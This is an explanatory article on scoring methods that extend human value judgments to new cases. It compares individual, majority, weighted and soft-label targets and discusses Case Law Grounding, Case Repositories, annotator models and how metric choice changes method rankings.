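# Individual Judges or Aggregate Verdicts: What to Score Against When Value Judgments Are Extended to New Cases

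## Extending value judgments from past cases and testing the result

Some organisations need more value judgments than people can make one at a time. An online forum has to decide which comments to take down, and a company that offers a chatbot has to decide which answers are appropriate when a user asks for legal advice. They can ask a limited number of people about a limited number of concrete situations, then extend those answers to situations nobody has reviewed. A trained model, a language model with instructions, or a group of people working from a file of old decisions can make these new judgments.

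Terms vary by field. Here a *contributor* is a person who supplies judgments; machine-learning papers usually say annotator, and studies of courts say judge or justice. A *case* is the specific situation or item a contributor judges, such as one comment or one question to a chatbot. A *verdict* is one contributor's answer on one case, such as "acceptable", "remove", or a rating of 4 out of 5. An *extension method* is any procedure that uses verdicts on past cases to predict verdicts on new ones.

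To test such a method, researchers collect verdicts on, say, 1,000 cases, give the method 900 of them and keep back the other 100. They then compare the method's predictions for these *held-out cases* with the verdicts people gave. The method's *fidelity* is how closely the two match. High fidelity doesn't mean the verdicts are wise, because a method can reproduce prejudice as accurately as good sense, and the test doesn't show which it has reproduced.

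Testing is complicated because people rarely all give the same answer. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. The sampling explains part of that disagreement, because the researchers deliberately took more comments from the range where a pilot had found the least agreement. Still, anyone who tests an extension method on data like these has to decide what counts as the right answer when the raters disagree.

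### Four standards for one held-out case

Take one comment and five contributors. Ana, Ben and Carla think the forum should remove it; Dev and Eve would keep it.

With an *individual target*, each prediction is scored against the verdict of the person it is about. The method has to make five predictions, and it gets a perfect score only if it predicts "remove" for Ana, Ben and Carla and "keep" for Dev and Eve. This is demanding because the data must include some information about each person.

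The *majority target* is the verdict that most contributors gave, here "remove". Scoring against it requires only one prediction. The *majority share* is the fraction of contributors who gave that verdict, here three fifths. The share doesn't affect the scoring, so a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote for "remove" have the same target.

A *weighted target* is also a single verdict, but some contributors or groups count for more. Jury learning, which builds a panel from predicted individual verdicts, is one way to produce such a target. Suppose the forum gives double weight to long-standing members, and only Dev and Eve qualify. "Keep" now wins by four to three. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the correct answer without any contributor changing their mind. The weights would matter in real data too. Kumar and colleagues found that, other factors being equal, the odds of a participant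 rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ and 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others come under attack. The researchers suspect that desensitisation explains the lower odds.

Another option is to replace the single verdict with a *soft label*, which records the share of contributors who gave each answer, such as 60% remove and 40% keep. Kumar and colleagues use a soft label called the "average toxicity score", the fraction of a comment's raters who chose "moderately toxic" or anything stronger, so a score of 0.4 means two raters out of five. Shares from so few people are imprecise. In a pilot where ten people rated each of 200 comments, two ratings were enough to come within 10% of the ten-person share for 37% of the comments, and five were enough for 78%. For the remaining comments, roughly one in five, a five-person share could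 still change noticeably with more ratings.

A soft label preserves the size of a disagreement but not who was on each side. If Ana and Ben vote to keep a second comment and the other three vote to remove it, the label is 60/40 again, with a different minority. Nobody could tell from a thousand such labels whether everyone is outvoted sometimes or Dev and Eve are outvoted every time.

### Accuracy, F1 and mean absolute error

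Having chosen a standard, researchers still need a way to count the misses. Three measures come up constantly.

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the standard. It misleads when one answer is rare. If only 5 comments in 100 deserve removal, a method that always answers "keep" is 95% accurate but finds none of the five.

*F1* deals with that problem by concentrating on one answer, usually the rare one, which here is "remove". It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the method's "remove" predictions that are right, and recall, the share of the comments deserving removal that the method flags. If 12 comments deserve removal and a method flags 8, 6 of them correctly, then precision is 75%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.60. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower figure, so a method gains little by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing, and the method that always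 answers "keep" gets zero.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) suits ratings, where some misses are worse than others. A lower MAE is better. Predictions of 3, 2 and 5 against true ratings of 4, 2 and 3 are off by 1, 0 and 2 points, which average to an MAE of 1.

All of these measures compare predictions with a correct verdict, which has to be chosen beforehand. For the comment above, predicting "remove" is 100% accurate when scored against the majority verdict and 60% accurate when scored against the five individual verdicts.

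### How Case Law Grounding extends past decisions

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents an extension method that is easy to follow from start to finish. Chen and Zhang argue that abstract guidelines leave edge cases open, while detailed ones grow so long that the people applying them overlook parts. One leaked set of Facebook's internal moderation manuals ran to over 1,400 pages. They call decision by written rules "constitutional grounding" and contrast it with the practice of common-law courts, where past decisions on similar facts guide the next one. They first posted the paper in October 2023. The procedure described next is from the version published in August 2025, which has new experiments.

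The first step is to retrieve past cases similar to the new one. Software converts the text of every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. It then selects the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case.

Next, a decision-maker selects precedents from those 15 past cases. In the human-led version, a person reads the list and marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. In the other version, a language model assesses each past case in a separate prompt, with no memory of the others. Each prompt includes the new case, one past case and the decision on that past case, and the model decides whether the past case is relevant.

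In the last step, synthesis, the software looks up how each selected precedent was decided and adopts the most common decision. If a decision-maker selects six precedents and four of them ended in removal, the answer is "remove", whatever the decision-maker thinks of the comment. The software breaks ties in favor of the decision whose precedent is closest to the new case. If the decision-maker selects no precedents, the software adopts the decision from the nearest past case.

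The person or model applying the precedents judges only which old cases resemble the new one, and the decisions in those cases determine the outcome. The paper calls such precedents binding.

### The test on five groups

The 2025 version tests the method on two kinds of task. In the moderation task, the decision is whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment, and the groups are the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a conflict). In the toxicity task, the decision is a rating from 1 to 5, and the data come from ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. One group has seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and the other has both seen them and been a target. The researchers planned a third group of people who had neither seen nor been the target of such posts, but dropped it because they couldn't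 find anyone who fit.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the data as precedents and another tenth for testing. Thirty-five Reddit users, recruited through advertisements aimed at the communities, and 60 workers from the survey platform Prolific each judged one batch of ten cases. Some used precedents, while the others saw a list of written rules and decided directly. The language model, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, did the same tasks both ways. It is now an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current one would score.

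The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of rules. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two approaches were equally accurate. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

| Group | Task | Gain, people selecting | Gain, language model selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen toxic posts, never a target | Toxicity, 1–5 | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
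| Has seen toxic posts and been a target | Toxicity, 1–5 | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | Keep or remove | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | Keep or remove | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Keep or remove | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

Four of the five groups show a clear gain in both versions, but the human-led moderation results rest on less data than they seem to. Recruitment on Reddit yielded only one batch for r/Coronavirus, so the largest gain in those results is based on ten comments, with about three people per approach. r/Games had two batches. r/AmItheAsshole had three, the most of any community, but it was the one where the effect disappeared. The researchers guess that its moderators are lenient in ambiguous situations, which would leave less for precedents to add.

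The toxicity comparison also favours precedents in a way that has little to do with case-based reasoning. Both toxicity groups got the same list of rules, which the researchers had adapted from the instructions to the original raters, while the precedents included each group's own past ratings. Only the precedents therefore gave any information about how the two groups differ.

These results replace those in the 2023 version, where Chen and Zhang reported that precedents raised people's accuracy from 49.6% to 59.2% on one task and from 50.8% to 61.7% on the other. Of these gains of 9.6 and 10.9 points, only the second was statistically significant. Nearly everything about the test changed between versions, so the larger gains in 2025 don't mean that the method got better. In 2023 the participants were 156 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk with no particular tie to the communities, and one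 of the two tasks was to say who was at fault in a personal conflict. Chen and Zhang had also picked 48 hard cases per task so that copying the decision of the most similar past cases would be right no more than half the time.

### What counted as the correct verdict

None of these tests used an individual's verdict as the target. For moderation, the correct verdict was what had happened to the comment on Reddit. That was an official decision by the community's volunteer moderators, and the paper takes it to represent the community, although ordinary members never voted on it. For toxicity, the correct verdict was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

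A rounded average can also differ from a majority verdict. If three members of a group rate a comment 1 and two rate it 5, the average is 2.6 and the "correct" answer becomes 3, which nobody chose. Each comment in the underlying data had five raters, who could belong to different groups, so a group's average is based on at most five people and possibly far fewer. The prompts to the language model remove the distinction between a group and an individual by describing the past ratings as the work of a single "user".

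Using the same ratings, Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, labels a comment toxic. Accuracy improved by 22% when they adjusted the score for each demographic group and by 86% when they adjusted it for each individual. Each participant had rated only twenty comments, so the individual cut-offs are based on very little evidence. Even if the true gain from them is much smaller, a good deal of the disagreement seems to lie within the groups.

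In the 2025 paper, participants also gave a decision of their own after going through the past cases, without being bound by the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from written rules. The exception was again r/AmItheAsshole, with a gain of 20 points. The researchers conclude that showing people similar cases isn't enough and that precedents need to bind. This conclusion follows if the aim is to reproduce the group's label. If the test had instead scored each output against the participant's own view, the free decision would have been correct by definition, because it is the participant's verdict, and every binding result that differed from it would have counted as an error.

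The same goes for agreement between participants, which Chen and Zhang reported as a second benefit in 2023. They measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Median kappa rose from −0.132 to 0.131 on the personal conflicts and from −0.105 to 0.328 on moderation. This should suit a forum that wants to treat similar comments alike. But if someone wants to know what each of five people thinks about a new case, a procedure that makes their answers converge may well destroy that information.

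### Public verdicts in Case Repositories

Case Law Grounding needs a collection of decided cases, and Reddit already had one. For newer questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to somebody with a legal problem, there may not be one. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to build one.

Feng and colleagues started with 33 questions about legal advice, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which features of a question should affect the chatbot's response, such as where the user lives or whether children are involved. On a poster about the project, the researchers counted 28 such features. The language model GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question that varied one feature. In one original question, the owner of a mobile game company asks about legal strategy. In the variants, the company's advertisers collect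 no data, collect it for themselves, or pass it on to the company.

Members of the public supply the verdicts as crowd workers. Each worker sees a case and five possible responses, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and rates each response from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is "to you", how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. The first two questions ask for a personal verdict, while the third asks for a guess about other people, which a worker might answer quite differently.

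Feng and colleagues assign cases to workers at random and let them edit the generated cases to remove nonsense. They don't say how several workers' ratings of one response become the judgment stored in the repository, or whether the repository stores each worker's judgment separately. The project's web page at the University of Washington describes the cases as something communities can judge "democratically". It says that people's preferences about AI responses are sometimes irreconcilable, but that people who lose will accept a precedent if they regard the process behind it as legitimate. Even if they do, the two processes it mentions, deliberation and voting, can produce different precedents from the same crowd. The page announces a pilot study of public ratings but doesn't give results.

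Another of the project's seed questions comes from a tenant whose guest won't move out. Suppose ten workers rate a detailed legal answer to it, and six give it a 5 while four give it a 1. The repository could record the average, 3.4, which suggests a mild approval that none of the ten expressed. It could instead record the majority verdict, "very appropriate", or keep all ten ratings, including the four strongly against. A chatbot that relies on this precedent for the next tenant's question could behave differently depending on which version is recorded. A held-out test built on the same version might give it a good score in all three cases, so the score alone would not show whose verdict was extended.

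## How the same predictions score against individuals and against the majority

If a method predicts a separate verdict for each contributor, researchers can score the same predictions in at least three ways. The scores can differ widely, and the ranking of two methods can reverse depending on which score is used.

Suppose there are n contributors. Contributor 1 gave m₁ verdicts on the held-out cases, and the method predicted c₁ of them correctly. Contributor 2 gave m₂, of which the method got c₂ right, and so on. The *pooled score* is the share of all verdicts that the method got right:

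pooled score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Every verdict counts equally here, so people who judged more cases have more influence. The *per-contributor score* takes two steps, working out the accuracy for each person and then averaging across people:

per-contributor score = (c₁/m₁ + c₂/m₂ + … + cₙ/mₙ) ÷ n

The *majority score* starts with a vote. On each case, the most common predicted verdict is the predicted majority, and the most common actual verdict is the observed majority:

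majority score = cases where the two majorities match ÷ all held-out cases

The pooled and per-contributor scores both use the individual target, and they are equal if everyone judged the same number of cases. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose Ana judged 900 held-out comments and Eve judged 100, and a method gets 95% of Ana's verdicts right but only 55% of Eve's. The pooled score is 91% and the per-contributor score is 75%.

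Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, had a good reason to average in two steps. In one of their tasks, five people judged whether the conclusion of an argument was justified by its premise. The test set had 524 verdicts from the busiest of the five and 68 from the least busy. Pooling would have given the busiest person 34% of the weight and the least busy 4%, while averaging by contributor gave each of them 20%. It also showed how unevenly a model served the five people. The best model had an average F1 of 66, but its scores for individual contributors ranged from 56 to 71. (These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for each possible answer, as are most of the F1 scores below.)

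The drawback is that noisy scores count as much as precise ones in the average. If a method's true accuracy is about 65%, chance alone will typically put a score from 68 verdicts off by about 6 percentage points, and a score from 524 verdicts off by about 2. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) uses a different weighting, averaging first over the contributors to each case and then over cases.

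### The ceiling for one verdict per case

Many methods, such as Case Law Grounding or a classifier given only a comment's text, produce just one verdict per case. Researchers can still score such a method against individuals by treating its verdict as the prediction for everybody, but disagreement among those individuals then limits how well it can score.

If kᵢ people judged case i and the majority share was sᵢ, a single verdict can match at most sᵢ × kᵢ of them, because no verdict was more common than the majority's. Adding this up over all the cases and dividing by the total number of verdicts gives

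pooled score ≤ (s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + …) ÷ (k₁ + k₂ + …)

When every case has the same number of contributors, the right-hand side is the average majority share. A method reaches this ceiling only if it predicts the majority verdict, or one tied with it, on every case.

A pooled accuracy of 85% is therefore hard to interpret without the average majority share. If that share is also 85%, a method that gives one verdict per case cannot score higher. A method that scores above the majority share must be giving different predictions for different people and getting some of the differences right. A lower score doesn't show whether a method can do this, because it may predict many individual differences correctly and still make many other mistakes.

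### A worked example with five contributors

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve each judge the same ten comments as either "remove" or "keep". The first four agree on every comment. Eve agrees with them on six and dissents on four. The majority share is 100% on six comments and 80% on four, for an average of 92%.

Method 1 predicts the majority verdict for everyone. It gets the majority right on all ten comments and makes four errors in 50 individual predictions, all of them about Eve. Its individual accuracy is therefore 92%, which is the ceiling.

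Method 2 predicts Eve perfectly but gets one of the other four people wrong on each comment, for ten errors in 50 predictions. It still predicts the majority verdict correctly every time. On the six unanimous comments, the predicted vote is 4–1 for the correct side. On the four where Eve dissents, the predicted vote is 3–2 for the correct side, because her dissent and the one wrong prediction are the only votes against it.

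| Score | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority score | 100% | 100% |
| Pooled score | 92% | 80% |
| Eve's verdicts only | 60% | 100% |
| Average for the other four | 100% | 75% |

The methods tie on the majority score, Method 1 leads on the pooled score, and Method 2 leads for Eve. Averaging by contributor gives the same scores as pooling, 92% for Method 1 and 80% for Method 2, because everyone judged ten comments. Dissent recall, the fraction of dissenting verdicts that a method predicts correctly, is 0% for Method 1 and 100% for Method 2.

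If the forum only wants to know what most of these five people would say, it has no reason to prefer either method. But if it later gives Eve five votes, enough to outweigh the other four people together, Method 1 would be right on six of the ten comments and Method 2 on all ten.

A pooled score of 80% can also occur with a majority score of 0%. Suppose all ten comments split 3–2 and a method gets four of the five people right each time, but the person it gets wrong is always in the majority. The predicted vote is then 2–3 on every comment, so the method gets every majority verdict wrong. With the same pooled score, the majority score can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how close the votes are and whose judgments the method gets wrong.

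In real data, errors tend to be larger for people like Eve. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for contributors who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error, where the maximum is 1. This effect is modest, but it remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms.

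### How voting cancels errors

Method 2 gets the majority right because it never makes more than one error on any comment. Much less accurate predictions can also get the majority right if each comment has more votes.

Take nine contributors, the size of the US Supreme Court, and two possible verdicts. Suppose a method predicts each person's verdict correctly with probability 0.7, and its errors are independent, so that a mistake about one person makes a mistake about another no more or less likely. If the nine people were in fact unanimous, the predicted majority is right whenever at least five of the nine predictions are right. The binomial formula gives the probability:

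Σ (r = 5 to 9) [9! ÷ (r! (9 − r)!)] × 0.7ʳ × 0.3⁹⁻ʳ ≈ 0.90

The method is right about individuals 70% of the time and about the majority 90% of the time.

A 5–4 vote is much harder to predict. Predicted votes for the majority side come from correct predictions about the five people in the majority and wrong predictions about the four dissenters. On average this gives 5 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.7 votes out of nine, compared with 6.3 in the unanimous case. The probability that the majority side gets at least five predicted votes is about 56%, barely better than chance. For a 7–2 vote it is about 77%.

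The method is equally accurate about individuals throughout, but its majority score depends on how divided the judges are on the test cases. It will therefore look much better on a test set full of near-unanimous cases than on one full of contested cases.

Assuming that the errors are independent is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, if the nine predictions on a case were always right or wrong together, the predicted majority would be right 70% of the time whatever the true vote. Compared with independent errors, this would lower the majority score most on unanimous cases, from 90% to 70%. It would raise the score on 5–4 cases, from 56% to 70%, because independent errors easily overturn a one-vote margin.

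Models that predict individual contributors' verdicts often use the same component to read the text for everyone, which can make their predictions correlated. If that component misreads a joke, the error can affect the prediction for every contributor. Heinisch and colleagues found that their models with a shared text reader had the best average scores but predicted almost the same verdict for everyone on a given case.

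Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlation can cost. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

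where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns voted independently predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would have produced fewer than one. Adding more judges with the same average correlation wouldn't help much, since the formula never gives more than 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6 votes.

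Other models show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models together were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

These figures don't transfer directly to predictions about individual people, because every model in both studies had the same target answer. Some of the models' "errors" in Kohli's study may also be defensible readings, since an answer shared by 45 out of 100 annotators counts as wrong. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

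### When the best method depends on the score

Something close to the worked example occurs in published results. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) compares a "single-task" model, which learns from majority verdicts and makes the same prediction for everyone, with a "multi-task" model, which has a separate output layer for each contributor. The table shows their F1 scores on three datasets, with the single-task model first in each pair.

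| Question to contributors | Per contributor | Pooled | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tweet offensive? | 66.8 / 61.9 | 72.0 / 74.2 | 78.6 / 79.0 |
| Is this reply ironic? | 58.6 / 57.3 | 60.2 / 66.8 | 64.1 / 65.5 |
| Is this tweet offensive to you? | 68.6 / 66.6 | 72.0 / 77.7 | 81.1 / 81.4 |

On all three datasets, the single-task model has the higher per-contributor score and the multi-task model has the higher pooled score. Their scores against the majority are nearly equal. The per-contributor difference is convincing only on the first dataset, because on the other two it is small compared with the variation between training runs.

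That lead probably arises because a separate output layer needs a reasonable number of verdicts to learn from. In the first dataset, 819 people gave an average of 60 verdicts each, but the standard deviation was 131, so a few people gave a large share of the verdicts. The multi-task model's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the quarter of contributors with the fewest verdicts and everybody else, compared with 3 points for the single-task model. Poor predictions for people with few verdicts hardly affect a pooled score, but they matter more in an average by contributor, which gives each person equal weight.

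*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) shows a similar reversal between two models that both make individual predictions. On the data about personally offensive tweets, its new model scored 73.8 per contributor against 71.1 for an earlier model, though that gap was within the variation between runs. On the pooled score, the new model was behind, with 76.2 against 80.0. On the irony data, it scored lower on both measures but was better at predicting how divided people would be about each case. Its predicted level of disagreement had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual level, against 0.20 for the earlier model, which suggests that a model can get better at predicting how many people will dissent while getting worse at predicting who will.

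In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline that reads only the text and four methods that also use information about the contributor. The simplest method, the "user token", adds a marker to the text that identifies the contributor. On seven collections of text, they first scored the predictions against individual verdicts. They then took the majority of the predicted verdicts for each text and scored it against the observed majority.

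In three of the seven collections, the method that scored best against individual verdicts did not score best against the majority verdict. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled with the emotions they express, the best method differed for five of the six emotions tested. For joy, the multi-task method ranked last of five against individual verdicts but first against the majority, three points ahead of the next method.

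Some of these changes are tiny. In a collection of posts from the social network Gab, two methods swapped ranks, but the leader was ahead by only 0.1 points each time. The change in the gap between the user token and the text-only baseline is better evidence, because it follows a pattern across the collections. The table gives the user token's lead in F1 points.

| Collection | Lead on individual verdicts | Lead on the majority |
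|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 9.0 | −0.5 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Social Chemistry (who is at fault) | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GoEmotions | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 0.4 | −3.2 |

In six of the seven datasets, knowing who the contributor was helped less with the majority than with individuals, and in two of those the text-only baseline predicted the majority better. This is roughly what the worked example would suggest, since information about Eve mostly corrects predictions of her dissents, which a vote then discards. Social Chemistry is an exception that this explanation doesn't cover. The negative figures also warrant some caution. HS-Brexit has only 1,120 tweets and the researchers tested on a tenth of the data, so a difference of half a point is far too small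 to establish that the baseline is better.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains a separate model for each contributor, or for each cluster of contributors who tend to agree, but combines the models' predictions by majority vote for the final evaluation. The cluster models did better than both the individual models and a model trained on majority verdicts. Because this evaluation scores the combined predictions, it doesn't establish which approach best predicts any given person's judgments.

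Rankings can shift even when researchers never score against a majority. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five ways of representing contributors on four datasets, scoring them on individual verdicts and on soft labels. No approach was best on every measure. For individual verdicts on sarcasm, one approach had the lowest mean absolute error, another the highest F1 and a third the highest ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate one answer from another. For ratings of whether two questions were paraphrases, the approach that came closest to individual ratings on the development data was fourth of five at predicting the distribution of ratings.

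The three researchers conclude that the choice of metric significantly influences which approach looks best. That seems right, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On the sarcasm data, mean absolute errors ranged only from 0.226 to 0.232 and F1 scores from 23.1 to 23.8, so chance could account for much of the change in rankings. Changing the test data had as much effect as changing the metric. On the irony dataset, an approach that combined contributors' demographic profiles with their past verdicts was best on the development data by error rate, F1 and ROC-AUC, but had the highest error rate of the five approaches on the official test set. None of the five was strong. On the paraphrase test, the best had an error of 0.29, against 0.08 for the leading entry in the competition.

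### Small panels and the majority target

A majority score also depends on who happened to judge each case. Suppose the forum has thousands of members, 60% of whom would remove a certain comment, and it asks five of them at random. At least three of the five would say "remove" about 68% of the time. In the remaining cases, nearly a third, the majority target would be "keep", and a method that correctly predicted what most members think would lose marks.

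The table shows how often a random panel has the same majority as the whole membership.

| Share of members on the majority side | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Small panels are good enough when nearly everyone agrees, but they are poor on divided comments, and increasing the panel from three to nine doesn't help much. If two separate panels of five judged comments on which members split 60–40, their majorities would match only about 57% of the time. We shouldn't expect a method to predict one panel's majority much better than that unless it knew something about the people on the panel. With 100 people per case, as in the data Kohli used, the panel's majority would agree with the membership's about 97% of the time, but few datasets have nearly that many people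 per case.

The collections that Sarumi and colleagues used are more typical. GoEmotions averages 3.6 verdicts per comment and the Gab collection averages 3.1. ArMIS has exactly three contributors, who described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man. Whenever they split 2–1, the majority target would flip if either person in the majority changed their mind or had been replaced by someone who disagreed.

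Sometimes there is no majority. Heinisch and colleagues describe a short complaint about a bike lane blocked by cars, which five people rated for how concrete it was. Two rated it high, two intermediate and one low. Any single answer is wrong for at least three of the five, and choosing one of the two most common ratings requires a rule for breaking the tie.

When there are two possible verdicts, an even number of contributors can tie. If a population splits 60–40, a random panel of six will tie about 28% of the time. HS-Brexit has six contributors for every tweet, but they weren't a random sample. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three had a Western background. If the two groups disagreed about whether a tweet was hate speech, the vote would be 3–3, and the tie-breaking rule would determine which group's verdict became the standard.

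## Predicting one contributor's verdict

Predicting what Eve in particular would say about a new comment requires some information about Eve. An *annotator model* takes a case and information about one contributor and predicts that contributor's verdict, often with a probability for each possible answer, such as 70% for "remove" and 30% for "keep". The prediction can change if a researcher replaces Eve with Ana and keeps the comment the same.

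The simplest information to give a model about a person is an identifier, such as "contributor 14", which training can link to that person's verdicts. The model can also be given the person's past verdicts, along with the cases they were about, when it makes a prediction. Some datasets add demographics such as age, gender or nationality. A model that has only demographics must predict the same verdict for everyone who shares them, such as two 34-year-old women from the same country. Jury learning predicts individual verdicts with a recommender model, similar to the software that predicts which films a customer will like.

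Even an excellent annotator model will score below 100%, because people sometimes answer differently when asked about the same case again.

### One model per person or one shared model

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares three ways to build an annotator model. All three start from BERT, an early language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, but they differ in how they turn those numbers into verdicts.

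The *ensemble* has a separate copy of BERT for each contributor, trained only on that contributor's judgments, so 18 contributors require 18 models.

The *multi-label* design uses one BERT for all contributors, followed by a layer with 18 outputs, each giving the probability that a particular contributor would call the text hateful. Most contributors judged only some of the texts, so training counts errors only where a verdict exists.

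The *multi-task* design also shares one BERT, but gives each contributor a separate output layer. The shared part learns from everyone's verdicts, and each output layer learns from one person's. The multi-label design is similar, because each of its 18 outputs also has its own weights. Differences between the two designs' scores may come as much from the details of training as from the designs.

The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen contributors judged whether posts were hate speech, with about three judging each post. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary BERT classifier on the majority labels. For the other designs, they took the majority of all 18 predicted verdicts, because the models had no information about which contributors had judged a post. The test therefore compares a predicted majority of 18 with an observed majority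 of about three.

Precision, recall and F1 in this table are for the answer "hateful".

| Design | Majority: precision | Majority: recall | Majority: F1 | Individual verdicts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | not reported |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 60.94 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 60.65 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 63.20 |

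The multi-task model beat the majority-trained model by about two points on the majority label, and its score varied less between runs. The whole gain came from precision. The multi-task model raised fewer false alarms but found 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the majority-trained model. Forum moderators who worry most about missing hate speech might still prefer the majority-trained model.

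The ensemble did worst at predicting the majority verdict, probably because some of its 18 models had little training data. The number of posts each contributor judged varied widely, with a mean of 4,807 and a standard deviation of 3,185. The ensemble also took longest to train, needing 158 minutes on four fifths of the data, compared with 22 for the multi-task model and 21 for the majority-trained one.

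The multi-task model's F1 scores of 63.20 on individual verdicts and 59.49 on majority labels use different answer keys, so they don't show that it predicts individuals better than majorities. For the same reason, the 63.20 doesn't show that it beats the ordinary classifier, which scored 57.32 on majority labels, by six points. The individual key contains 86,529 separate verdicts, while the majority key contains one label per post. If one contributor in three calls a post hateful, the individual key gains a "hateful" answer and the majority key doesn't. The two keys therefore contain different proportions of "hateful" answers, and F1 depends on that proportion. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that the tasks aren't directly comparable.

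The table has no score for the majority-trained model on individual verdicts, so it doesn't show whether modelling contributors helps to predict them. The researchers could have computed this score by using the model's answer for every contributor. Comparisons within the last column are fair, and the multi-task model leads there by more than two points. But the score pools all the verdicts, so the contributors who gave the most verdicts dominate it.

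### Mixed results on GoEmotions

The multi-task model was less consistently ahead on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled by 82 contributors. The researchers treated each of six emotions as a separate yes-or-no question and again scored predictions against the majority. The multi-task model scored one or two points higher than the majority-trained model on joy and sadness, but up to four points lower on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The ranges across repeated runs largely overlapped.

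Twenty-nine of the 82 contributors had fewer than 1,000 verdicts in the training data, and six had fewer than 100. On average, contributors marked fear in only 1.6% of comments and joy in only 4.0%. At that rate, a contributor with 100 verdicts would have marked fear once or twice, and some contributors had no positive examples for their output layer to learn from.

When the researchers kept only the 53 contributors with more than 1,000 verdicts, the multi-task model led on four of six emotions, each by less than a point, and trailed by two points on disgust. Standard deviations were mostly between two and six points, so the model looks neither better nor worse overall. Dropping the other 29 contributors also doesn't help predict their verdicts.

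### How the LeWiDi-2025 competition scored predictions

The 2025 edition of LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") shows more clearly how newer methods perform, because the organisers scored every team on the same hidden verdicts. The fifteen teams that entered could predict individual verdicts, soft labels or both, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Question | Possible answers | Contributors | Average training verdicts per contributor |
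|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Is this reply ironic? | Yes or no | 506 | 120 |
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic is this response? | 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 |
| Paraphrase | Do these two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 |
| Inference | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | One or more of the three | 4 | 361 |

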